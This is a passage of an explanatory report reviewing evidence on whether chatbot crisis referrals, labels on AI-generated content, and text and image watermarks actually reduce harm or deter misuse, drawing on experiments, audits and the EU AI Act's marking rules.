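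People who read the tailored message did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Some may have called later, but this can't be checked because the helpline is anonymous.

The trials' results may conflict because the Dutch team asked both groups why they were hesitating, while Koko asked only the treatment group. Perhaps being asked helps people more than the response they then receive. Fewer than 10% of people who took the website's ordinary self-test went on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the Dutch trial, at least 22% of the reluctant participants clicked through, even counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal. But they were volunteers and saw a different final page with only two buttons, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

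Search engines have shown helpline notices for much longer than chatbots have. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) made use of a difference between two search engines. Google showed the notices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Bing showed them only in the first two. They found no statistically significant differences in how often people searched again about suicide, and no sign that the notices did harm. However, search records don't include phone calls, so a notice could have prompted many calls without changing what people searched for.

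*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) measured calls from an advertisement for the American crisis line. The advertisement appeared 16,505 times beside suicide-related searches and led to 101 calls, or about six per thousand appearances. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many of the callers would have found the number anyway. It also cites American reports that search-engine banners had increased calls by 10% in some instances. If that is right, a plain referral brings in some extra callers, though people searching for information may respond differently from people who came to a chatbot to talk.

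### From contact to lives saved

Even a reliable count of calls would be only an indirect measure of deaths prevented. The best recent evidence on deaths comes from the launch of the 988 crisis line in July 2022, when an easily remembered number replaced a longer one. People contacted the line 3.7 million times in 2022 and 6.5 million times in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

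AJMC (2026) reports a study that used earlier trends to predict how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the new number. The prediction up to the end of 2024 was 39,901 deaths, but the actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower. Deaths were 18.2% below the prediction in the states where answered calls grew most and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake.

The difference between the states is more informative than the national total. Suicide was falling nationally (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026), and the drop of more than a tenth in the low-uptake states suggests that other causes contributed. If those states show roughly what would have happened without a large rise in calls, the extra calls account for up to about 8 percentage points of the fall elsewhere. Their contribution could be smaller, because states that answered many more calls may also have improved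 their mental health services in other ways. The study also found smaller reductions among people over 65, who use the line less, which is consistent with 988 having helped.

This makes it more plausible that a chatbot's referral could save a life, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Callers reached 988 by many routes, and most of them presumably wanted to talk to someone. A person who calls only because a chatbot suggested it may benefit less, or may benefit more if nobody else would have reached them. Deaths are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure how often referrals prevent them.

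### What a trial can withhold

There is a good ethical case for requiring referrals before anyone has proved that they work. They cost almost nothing to provide, the death they might prevent is irreversible, and the search-engine study found no sign of harm. Cheng and Yom-Tov recommended keeping helpline notices even though they detected no benefit. The main danger is that a developer will treat the phone number as a complete response to someone in distress.

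The case for acting early is weaker for reminders, because they might hurt the isolated people they are supposed to protect. A lawmaker could reasonably reply that children are less clear about what a companion chatbot is and would benefit from a break after three hours. California's message makes that harder to check because it combines a statement that the chatbot isn't human with advice to take a break, and either could cause any effect.

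The same considerations limit what researchers can do. A trial that hid the crisis line from half of its suicidal participants would show what a referral achieves, but few ethics committees would approve it. Jaroszewski and colleagues gave everyone the list of services and let people who said they were "very likely" to use it skip the additional messages, because they thought it would be unethical to delay them. This made the result harder to interpret, because the team had not asked the comparison group how likely they were to seek help and so couldn't compare the reluctant people in the two groups.

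Consent is also difficult. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research on their posts, but Jaroszewski and colleagues ask whether apps should tell people more about such experiments. The Dutch team asked for consent, so it could study only people willing to join a trial while having severe suicidal thoughts.

Researchers can avoid the worst of these problems by giving everyone the referral and varying what the chatbot does next. Nobody knows whether it should repeat its advice, ask what is stopping the person, or offer to stay in the conversation while they call. A company could assign users to these responses at random without denying anyone a response known to be better. With users' permission, the crisis line could record who made contact, so the result wouldn't depend on users' own reports.

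From July 2027, chatbot operators must tell California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. The law excludes anything else from the report, so the state will not learn how many people contacted the crisis line after a referral.

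## Do labels on AI-made content change what people believe and share?

Labels on AI-made content are for its audience, who may not know that AI was involved, whereas chatbot warnings are for people who have chosen to use an AI system. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union, China and California among the places that now require developers or publishers to mark or disclose such content. Most of the largest social media platforms also have their own labelling measures.

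*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using a label to tell viewers that content was made with AI and using it to warn them that the content may mislead. A label achieves the first aim if viewers learn that AI was involved, even if they believe the content as much as before. It achieves the second only if they become less likely to believe or share false content, ideally without losing trust in true content.

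Suppose a charity illustrates an accurate report about a flood with an AI-made picture, while someone else posts a real photograph of an old flood and claims to have taken it today. An "AI-generated" label would apply only to the charity's post, even though the other post makes the false claim.

### Persuasive messages with a named author

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people discount an argument when they know AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. The team chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading readers. It told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, another third that a human policy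 expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

The most relevant comparison is between the AI label and no label, because most human writing has no label either. Gallegos and colleagues estimated that people who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further towards the message than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label could have removed up to about 18% of the message's effect, but probably no more. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning about AI persuasion that explained how a model might mislead people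 removed at least a quarter of the effect.

Two features of the study's design may partly explain why the AI label had so little effect. The label described the author as an *expert* model, which could have reassured people, whereas a platform's label doesn't describe the AI as an expert. The team had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so someone who judged the arguments on their merits had no strong reason to change their mind on learning who wrote them. The result therefore doesn't show that a label would fail to protect people from a lie.

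### How wording affects belief and sharing

In two experiments in late 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-made and misleading. The first experiment compared posts without a label to posts with one of four labels.

All four labels made people less likely to believe the post. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. The labels that didn't mention AI also reduced willingness to share the post, but the "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on sharing (a change of -0.04, with an interval from -0.15 to 0.08).

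The second experiment tested labels that combined the two aims. A label stating that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label again had no detectable effect on sharing. The other labels had weaker effects on sharing than in the first experiment, and many of those effects were not significant once Wittenberg and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that stronger wording reduces sharing therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

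People can doubt a post and still want to share it, perhaps because it is funny or about someone they dislike, so labels that raise doubt may not slow the spread of fakes. If sharing stays the same, labels can protect later viewers only if they stay attached when people repost the content.

According to research reviewed by Wittenberg and colleagues, labelling content that fact-checkers have judged false generally reduces both belief and sharing, even among people inclined to dismiss the label as biased. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which an "AI-generated" label on news headlines had about a third of the effect of a "False" label.

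This is probably because viewers learn from a fact-check whether the claim is true, but have to guess from an AI label. Those guesses explain why the AI label lowered belief at all. Wittenberg's participants reported that it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although it contained no information about that. The advantage of fact-checks is less clear for pictures, since belief did not differ statistically significantly between the "False" and "AI-generated" labels in the first experiment.

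Fact-checks also take much more work than AI labels, because someone has to investigate each claim, while a platform can automatically label the AI content it recognises. Replacing fact-checks with AI labels would cover more posts, but the labels would be weaker and would often appear on accurate posts.

### When the labelled post is true

Every post in Wittenberg's experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement. On a real platform, people also use AI to illustrate or write true things. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

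Altay and Gilardi found the same for headlines. Their participants did not equate "AI-generated" with "false", but they assumed that AI had written the whole story without human supervision, which would be wrong if a journalist had used AI only to tidy up a paragraph.

Many of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults instead, and the label still made an article seem less accurate.

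Labels can do harm when they make people trust useful content less. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who learned at the start that AI had helped create the message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of the information. But people who found out afterwards lost trust in the organisation that sent it. A health agency may therefore do better to disclose its use of AI, even though this makes the message less effective, because the public may find out anyway.

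A more alarming result came from an experiment in China, in which 433 people, mostly aged 21 to 40, rated the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all the posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four from accurate information and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Randomly selected posts had a red notice at the top saying that a system had detected the content as AI-generated.

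The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The reported figures imply that it raised the credibility of the false ones by about 0.71 points. People rated accurate posts about 0.8 points more credible than false ones without the notice, but rated both about the same with it.

The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes its false claims look more factual, but also as cold, which makes it seem worse at explaining things. They think the first effect may be stronger in China, where attitudes to AI are more favourable than in many Western countries. Participants with a more negative view of AI did give false posts a smaller boost, but only on one of the two topics.

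The Chinese result comes from one experiment with eight posts, and it conflicts with most of the other experiments. The researchers chose false posts that people had found unconvincing in a pilot, which left plenty of room for their ratings to rise. A smaller online experiment by Li, Yang and Yu, with 236 participants, found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility. Still, the Chinese result is a good reason to test labels in each country before relying on them there, since most of the encouraging evidence comes from Americans and Europeans.

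### What people infer from a missing label

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. If viewers expect platforms to label AI content, they may assume an unlabelled picture is real.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). Each user saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, had a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

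The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of the pictures it appeared on by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label had almost the same effect. People who had seen labels on other posts rated unlabeled pictures 1.9 points more authentic than people who had not. This difference is about a fifth the size of the direct effect, and its confidence interval excludes zero.

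A small rise can matter a lot if most fakes have no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts look for deepfakes, meaning synthetic or manipulated content that could pass for genuine. Among posts on subjects where deception could do serious harm, the platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes. The median deepfake had 160,000 views. Creators will not label all the rest, because the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity.

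Suppose the German results applied to 100 deepfakes, 33 of which had labels. Perceived authenticity would fall by 9.1 points for those 33 and rise by 1.9 points for the other 67. The average across all 100 would fall by 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 if labels had no effect on the unlabelled ones. If platforms labelled fewer than about 17% of the fakes, the average would rise, and viewers would be slightly more deceived than with no labels.

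This calculation is probably too pessimistic. It uses the same rise for unlabelled posts even when labels are rare, although people who seldom see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. The 1.9-point rise is also an average across real photographs and unlabelled fakes. The rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled fakes, and the second figure is not distinguishable from zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their experiment was too small to establish whether the two rises differ.

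More trust in real photographs is usually good, because the events in them took place, but it can mislead people when a real photograph accompanies a false claim, as in the example of the old flood. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested such combinations with 1,354 people. Labeling AI-made images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with those images, but more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. They relied on the labels to judge whether the claims were true, which an AI label can't show.

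Fact-checkers' labels have the same side effect. In research by Pennycook and colleagues that Pawelczyk's team discusses, putting warnings on some headlines made the others seem more accurate. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the flagged headlines, which makes the side effect larger, relative to the benefit, than the one for AI labels. Pennycook's team fixed the problem by adding a "Verified" label to headlines that had passed a check, so that people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "human-made" label might do the same for pictures, but they did not test one.

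### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

Labeling every fake would not help much if people still believed what they had seen. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos they made themselves. In one, an invented local government official appears to admit taking a bribe.

In an experiment with 275 Americans, 86.5% of those who watched the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of what was in the video. The figure was 47.1% among those who first read that the platform had flagged it as a deepfake, and 10.4% in a comparison group whose video had the incriminating words drowned out by background noise. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence.

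Disbelief in the warning explains only part of the video's remaining influence. In an earlier experiment, of the 52 participants who saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 54% still concluded from its content that the official was guilty. A third experiment used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and half of those who accepted that it was fake believed the confession.

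These participants may have been less confused than they seem. The official existed only in the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond what the video showed. They might have treated it as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small. In the experiment with 275 people, only 34 saw the deepfake after reading that the platform had flagged it.

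*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) was a larger follow-up that gave participants more information. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read several statements about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Some of them first read a warning that someone had identified the video as a deepfake and that its content was probably untrue.

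The reported statistics imply that this warning lowered people's belief in the politician's guilt by about three quarters of a standard deviation. That is a large effect, several times that of the AI labels in the experiments with pictures. But participants who saw the warning were still more inclined to think the politician guilty than people who never saw the video.

The warning may have worked so well because it told people what to conclude about the claim as well as where the video came from, and because it stayed on the screen for at least five seconds before the video began. A small label beneath a post does neither, so the result doesn't show how well current platform labels work.

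A strong warning that is wrong can lead people to discount real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some people a genuine video of the official's confession. Without a warning, 89.7% judged him guilty because of it, but only 65.8% did when a warning falsely identified the video as a deepfake. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming that the recording is fake, and a platform that mislabelled the recording would help the politician do so.

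Damage to someone's reputation may be harder to prevent than a false belief, because a viewer can know that a politician never made an offensive remark and still like that politician less after watching a fake video of it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants rated fake videos of politicians as far less believable than genuine material, but the videos still harmed the politicians' reputations.

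### From survey answers to behaviour on a platform

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, in which people look at a post because a researcher has asked them to. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the label at first, even though they were shown only one post. People scrolling through hundreds of posts presumably miss labels more often.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. In the experiment, 2,870 British adults saw a real news article with either a news agency's photograph or an AI-made picture of the same scene, with or without a label giving the image's source. They then chose whether to sign up for the publisher's weekly newsletter.

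Few people took in the label. Afterwards, 51.6% of those who were shown it said the AI picture was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who weren't. When the real photograph had no credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated too. Participants had time to take in the label, since they spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the article.

Sign-ups hardly changed either, at 37.0% with the unlabelled AI picture and 37.2% with the labelled one. Adena and colleagues calculate that the experiment could rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

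People who thought they had seen an AI picture were about 10 points less likely to sign up for the newsletter than people who thought it was real, whichever picture they had seen. Adena and colleagues infer that people's beliefs about the picture influence demand, and that the label had little effect because it changed few of those beliefs. This is plausible, but the team did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusts the media might both suspect that a photograph is fake and decline the newsletter.

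Making a label more noticeable might change more beliefs, but adding detail may not be enough. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI-made images with labels at three levels of detail. They found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the level of detail did not affect how they engaged with the images.

Labels may reduce engagement in some settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found it can decline for labelled content. A drop in engagement is harder to interpret than a drop in belief in a false claim. If people scroll past everything with an AI label, fewer of them will see fakes, but fewer will also see accurate posts, such as a charity's flood report. Raw counts of likes and shares can also mislead, because AI-made posts may be duller than other posts and so get less engagement even without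 a label.

A platform could get a much better answer by testing labels on its own users. It could show everyone the same AI-made posts, vary the wording of the label at random, and count how often each group shared them. It could then give a sample of those users a short survey about what they believed. To learn whether the label helps people tell true from false, the platform would have to record the results separately for accurate and misleading posts, and for posts without a label.

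If labels reduce engagement, creators will have a reason not to use them. Rijsbosch and colleagues review earlier audits in which creators, rather than platforms, had applied most of the AI labels. Creators who earn money from views would lose some of it by labelling their content, and those trying to deceive people are unlikely to label it anyway. The more labels put people off, the more their coverage will depend on whether platforms can detect AI-made content.

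## Do watermarks deter misuse?

To label AI-made content automatically, a platform must be able to recognise it, and hidden watermarks are one way to make that possible. They might also discourage misuse, since a student may hesitate to hand in a chatbot's essay if the school can find out where it came from. The European Commission says the EU's rules on marking and labelling AI content address "risks of deception and manipulation".

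### How a model hides a mark in its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it estimates the probability of each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, so the model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermark uses a secret key to influence choices like this one.

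*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes two ways to watermark a language model's text. One uses a key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick green tokens. The other keeps the model's token probabilities unchanged and uses the key to generate the random numbers that choose each token. Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, normally uses the second method. It draws several candidate tokens, scores each using the key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through a knockout tournament that favours high scores.

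The text reads normally, but a detector with the same key can recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than expected by chance. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the key favours half of the available words at each step. A 200-word text written without the key would contain about 100 favoured words. If the watermark raises the share to 60%, the model's text would contain about 120. A detector that flags any text with 117 or more would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts and catch about 70% of marked ones.

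In a 50-word text, the expected counts are 25 and 30, which are much harder to tell apart. A detector with the same rate of false alarms would catch only about 16% of the marked texts.

Code is difficult for a similar reason. Much of a computer program is as constrained as the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" is right and the key can't affect the choice. If the model had a real choice at only 50 of 200 words, the expected count would be 105, and the detector would catch about 5% of marked texts. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required.

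Images offer more room for a watermark than text does, because a developer can change pixels slightly or build a pattern into the random noise from which the model makes the image. Many developers also attach signed metadata, a note in the file about its origin, but social media platforms often remove it when someone uploads the file.

### When is misuse no longer worth it?

A simple condition describes when a penalty deters someone:

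> perceived chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from misuse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gains 10 from handing in a chatbot's essay and loses 50 if caught. The penalty deters the student only if they think the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Because deterrence depends on what the student believes, even an excellent detector doesn't deter someone who has never heard of it.

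The chance of punishment also depends on how often the school checks essays and punishes the students it flags. Suppose the school checks half of all essays, the detector flags 80% of the watermarked essays it checks, and the school punishes 40% of the students flagged. A student who submits a watermarked essay then has a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16% chance of punishment. This is below the 20% at which cheating stops being worthwhile, so a student who knows these figures will still cheat. A perfect detector would raise the chance to exactly 20%, while checking every essay with the original detector would raise it to 32%.

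These figures apply only if students leave the mark intact. People can weaken or remove a text watermark by rewriting or translating the text, or avoid it by using a model that doesn't add one. If the effort of avoiding the mark lowers the student's gain from cheating by 3, the net gain is still 7, however large the penalty.

A watermark mainly deters people who know about it and can't be bothered to get round it. Suppose 100 students are tempted to cheat, and 30 of them would take the trouble to avoid the watermark. If the school checks every essay and all the students know the odds of being caught, only the other 70 stop. But students who know about the watermark are also the most likely to learn how to avoid it, and those who don't know about it won't be deterred until the school catches somebody.

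*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that watermarks can deter misuse even if they can be defeated, because making AI content even modestly harder to produce and spread may put off some people who would misuse it. Supporters of refusals make the same argument. Brookings, a US think tank, considers it realistic to identify most content from popular models, but expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

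The size of the penalty varies even more than the chance of getting caught. A school can easily identify and punish a student, whose name is on the essay. Someone running a scam from an anonymous account is harder to punish. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat, so a detector could show that Claude probably helped to write a message, but not who sent it. A platform could close the account, but the scammer may be able to open another within minutes. The penalty is therefore close to zero for some of the people whose misuse does the most harm.

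Developers could increase the penalty by giving each user a different mark. Susser and colleagues think this is feasible for video but much less so for text, which has less room for a signal. Individual marks would also let companies and governments trace what people write, including people who have done nothing wrong.

### How many flags would be wrong?

A detector with a low rate of false alarms can still lead to many false accusations if most of the texts it checks are unmarked. Suppose it checks a million texts, of which 100,000 carry the watermark. If it catches 90% of the marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked ones, it makes 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, so one flag in eleven is wrong.

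The table shows how this changes with the share of marked texts and the quality of the detector.

| Marked texts in a million | Share of marked texts caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 100,000 | 39% | 1% | 39,000 | 9,000 | about 1 in 5 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | more than half |
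| 100,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90,000 | 900 | about 1 in 100 |

The table shows that even when a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged student used AI could be below 50%. A teacher who hears the 1% figure might think the chance is 99%. Susser and colleagues worry about this kind of mistake. They think courts could handle such evidence, because lawyers can challenge it and experts can explain it, but a university investigating plagiarism often has no comparable process.

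Each developer has its own key, so someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text has to consult several detectors. If five detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate and make independent errors, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked text is about 4.9%. In the original example of a million texts, roughly a third of the flags would then be wrong.

A correct flag can also mislead, because the watermark shows only that a model chose the words, not that anyone broke a rule. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the whole original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry an AI signature even though the press office's own staff drafted it. A model that only lightly proofreads a text may add too few words for the watermark to be detected. If half of the marked texts in the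 example came from people who were allowed to use AI, only 45,000 of the 99,000 flags would point to misuse.

In 2024, OpenAI had developed a text watermark but had not released it. The company was concerned about false alarms, and wrote in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that even a low rate would produce many of them across a large volume of text. It also feared that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

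A school that takes these problems seriously will want more evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student, before it punishes anyone. This is fairer, but it weakens the deterrent because a flag is less likely to lead to a penalty.

### From voluntary marking to a legal duty

Until recently, many developers did not mark their content at all. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and just four (8%) had adequate labels for deepfakes. The team counted only labels within the image itself, because a notice elsewhere on the generator's website would be lost as soon as someone shared the picture.

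The low figures are unsurprising because developers have commercial reasons to leave content unmarked. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that developers often want to let customers create content without a sign that AI made it. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) also doubt that developers would adopt marking widely without outside pressure, since it may discourage people from using their tools.

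In the EU, that pressure now comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generative AI systems have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that fail to mark their output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Information Age reports that the duty does not cover very short texts. Companies also don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, according to Cobalt, a law firm.

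The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can rely on the code's measures to show that it complies with the law. Companies that don't sign have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

The audit's 38% is now out of date. OpenAI, for example, adds signed metadata and Google's SynthID watermark to its images and runs a page where anyone can check a file. The French developer Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on the day the transition period ended. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the company's own text watermark and reports that the detector catches 91% to 95% of marked texts with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A repeat of the 2025 audit would show how far the law has changed practice among smaller companies.

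Article 50's marking duty requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but for an ordinary text it does not oblige a school, employer or platform to look for the mark or act on it. A machine-readable mark does not notify readers either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, turning the mark into a visible label is a separate step, and largely the responsibility of whoever publishes the content. Audiences may also react to a visible label in ways its designers did not intend.

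### Claude's watermark and its critics

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, because it had no lasting way to limit the mark to the EU. Users can't turn it off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, including many released before the EU law took effect. On six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a software developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

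The announcement annoyed many users. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of people cancelling their subscriptions. Some users complained variously that the watermark would spoil code, that it secretly identified them, that it was useless because anyone could remove it, or that nobody could escape it. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All About Writing* objected to the idea that one word is as good as another. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

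Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint about quality. They couldn't compare Claude with and without its watermark, so they used the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it but with the same starting point for its random choices, and once without it and with a different starting point. Comparing the two answers without the watermark showed how much ordinary answers differ by chance.

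The watermark affected prose no more than a change of starting point did. An AI judge that wasn't told which answers were watermarked rated most pairs as ties, and overall it preferred the watermarked answer almost exactly half the time. The team also tested the models on 364 programming problems. Gemma's code passed its tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it, a difference well within chance. Llama's pass rate was 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it, so the complaint about code had some basis for Llama, but the drop was small.

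Detection was weaker. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages from either model, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code it did little better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart.

If a student gains 10 from handing in a 200-token AI-written answer and the penalty is 50, a school using that detector would have to check and punish more than half of the time to deter a student who knew the odds. Commercial products may do better, since the public SynthID software also includes a trained detector that the team didn't use. In the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 樊 (2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain, the text watermark it launched in October 2026. On psychology texts, with the same 1% target for false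 alarms, textGrain caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. At 80%, the school would have to check and punish only a quarter of the time.

Outsiders can't confirm how well the commercial watermarks work. As Nemecek and colleagues explain, nobody outside Anthropic can compare marked and unmarked answers from the same Claude model, see how strongly the company applies the mark, or measure how often its detector flags human writing that Claude has edited. The claim that the mark doesn't identify users is especially hard to check. The published method embeds no information about users, but a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to its source by checking which key matches. The marked text would look the same to everyone else. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence that Anthropic does this, and say that only an independent audit of the keys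 could show whether it does.

This uncertainty could strengthen or weaken deterrence. Users who wrongly believe the mark reveals their identity may be more cautious than necessary, while those who believe a free tool removes it may feel safe when they are not. Nemecek and colleagues collected these beliefs from public discussion but did not estimate how many people held each.

### Looking for the effect on misuse

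The best-known evidence on how users react comes from surveys that OpenAI commissioned or ran in April 2023, which the Wall Street Journal reported and the software developer Willison (2024) quotes. People worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

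The last figure may be evidence that watermarks can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they deter misuse. The question was about using ChatGPT, and some of those users may have disliked the idea of a hidden mark even if they had nothing to hide. The figure is also based on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did later.

The mention of a rival also matters. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* left it out, which makes the result sound like a general reluctance to use a marked chatbot. With the rival included, the result more naturally suggests that people would switch to it. If people intending misuse did the same, watermarks would displace the misuse rather than deter it, and Willison concluded that watermarks were ineffective and bad for business. The EU's rules have weakened this objection by requiring every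 provider in the European market to mark its output. Users who want an unmarked model now have fewer good alternatives, though they can still run an open model on their own computers.

Before these watermarks arrived, schools and employers could already check for AI writing with software that looks for typical features of AI prose and needs no key. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four such detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never flagged human text as AI or missed AI text. It was the only one to keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text, and its performance largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words.

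If other institutions can get similar results, a watermark may add little deterrence, because the right comparison is with a school that already uses a good detector, not one that has no way to check. At such a school, a watermark would deter only the students who think they could fool the existing detector but not the watermark. A watermark does have an advantage as evidence, because the developer can calculate its false-alarm rate from the way the mark works, without assuming that people and machines will go on writing differently.

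Jabarian and Imas measured the accuracy of detectors, Nemecek and colleagues measured quality and detection, and the 2025 audit measured adoption. OpenAI surveyed people about their intentions. None of these studies measured whether people handed in fewer AI-written essays, posted fewer fake reviews or made fewer deceptive images because of a watermark, so this evidence doesn't test the belief that watermarks deter misuse.

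Text watermarks have also had little chance to deter anyone so far, because few people can check for them. Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies. OpenAI offers its own only to approved researchers and professional institutions. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". There is a good reason to limit access, since people could use an open detector to test whether they had removed a mark, but it also means that students have no reason to fear the detector if their teachers can't use it.

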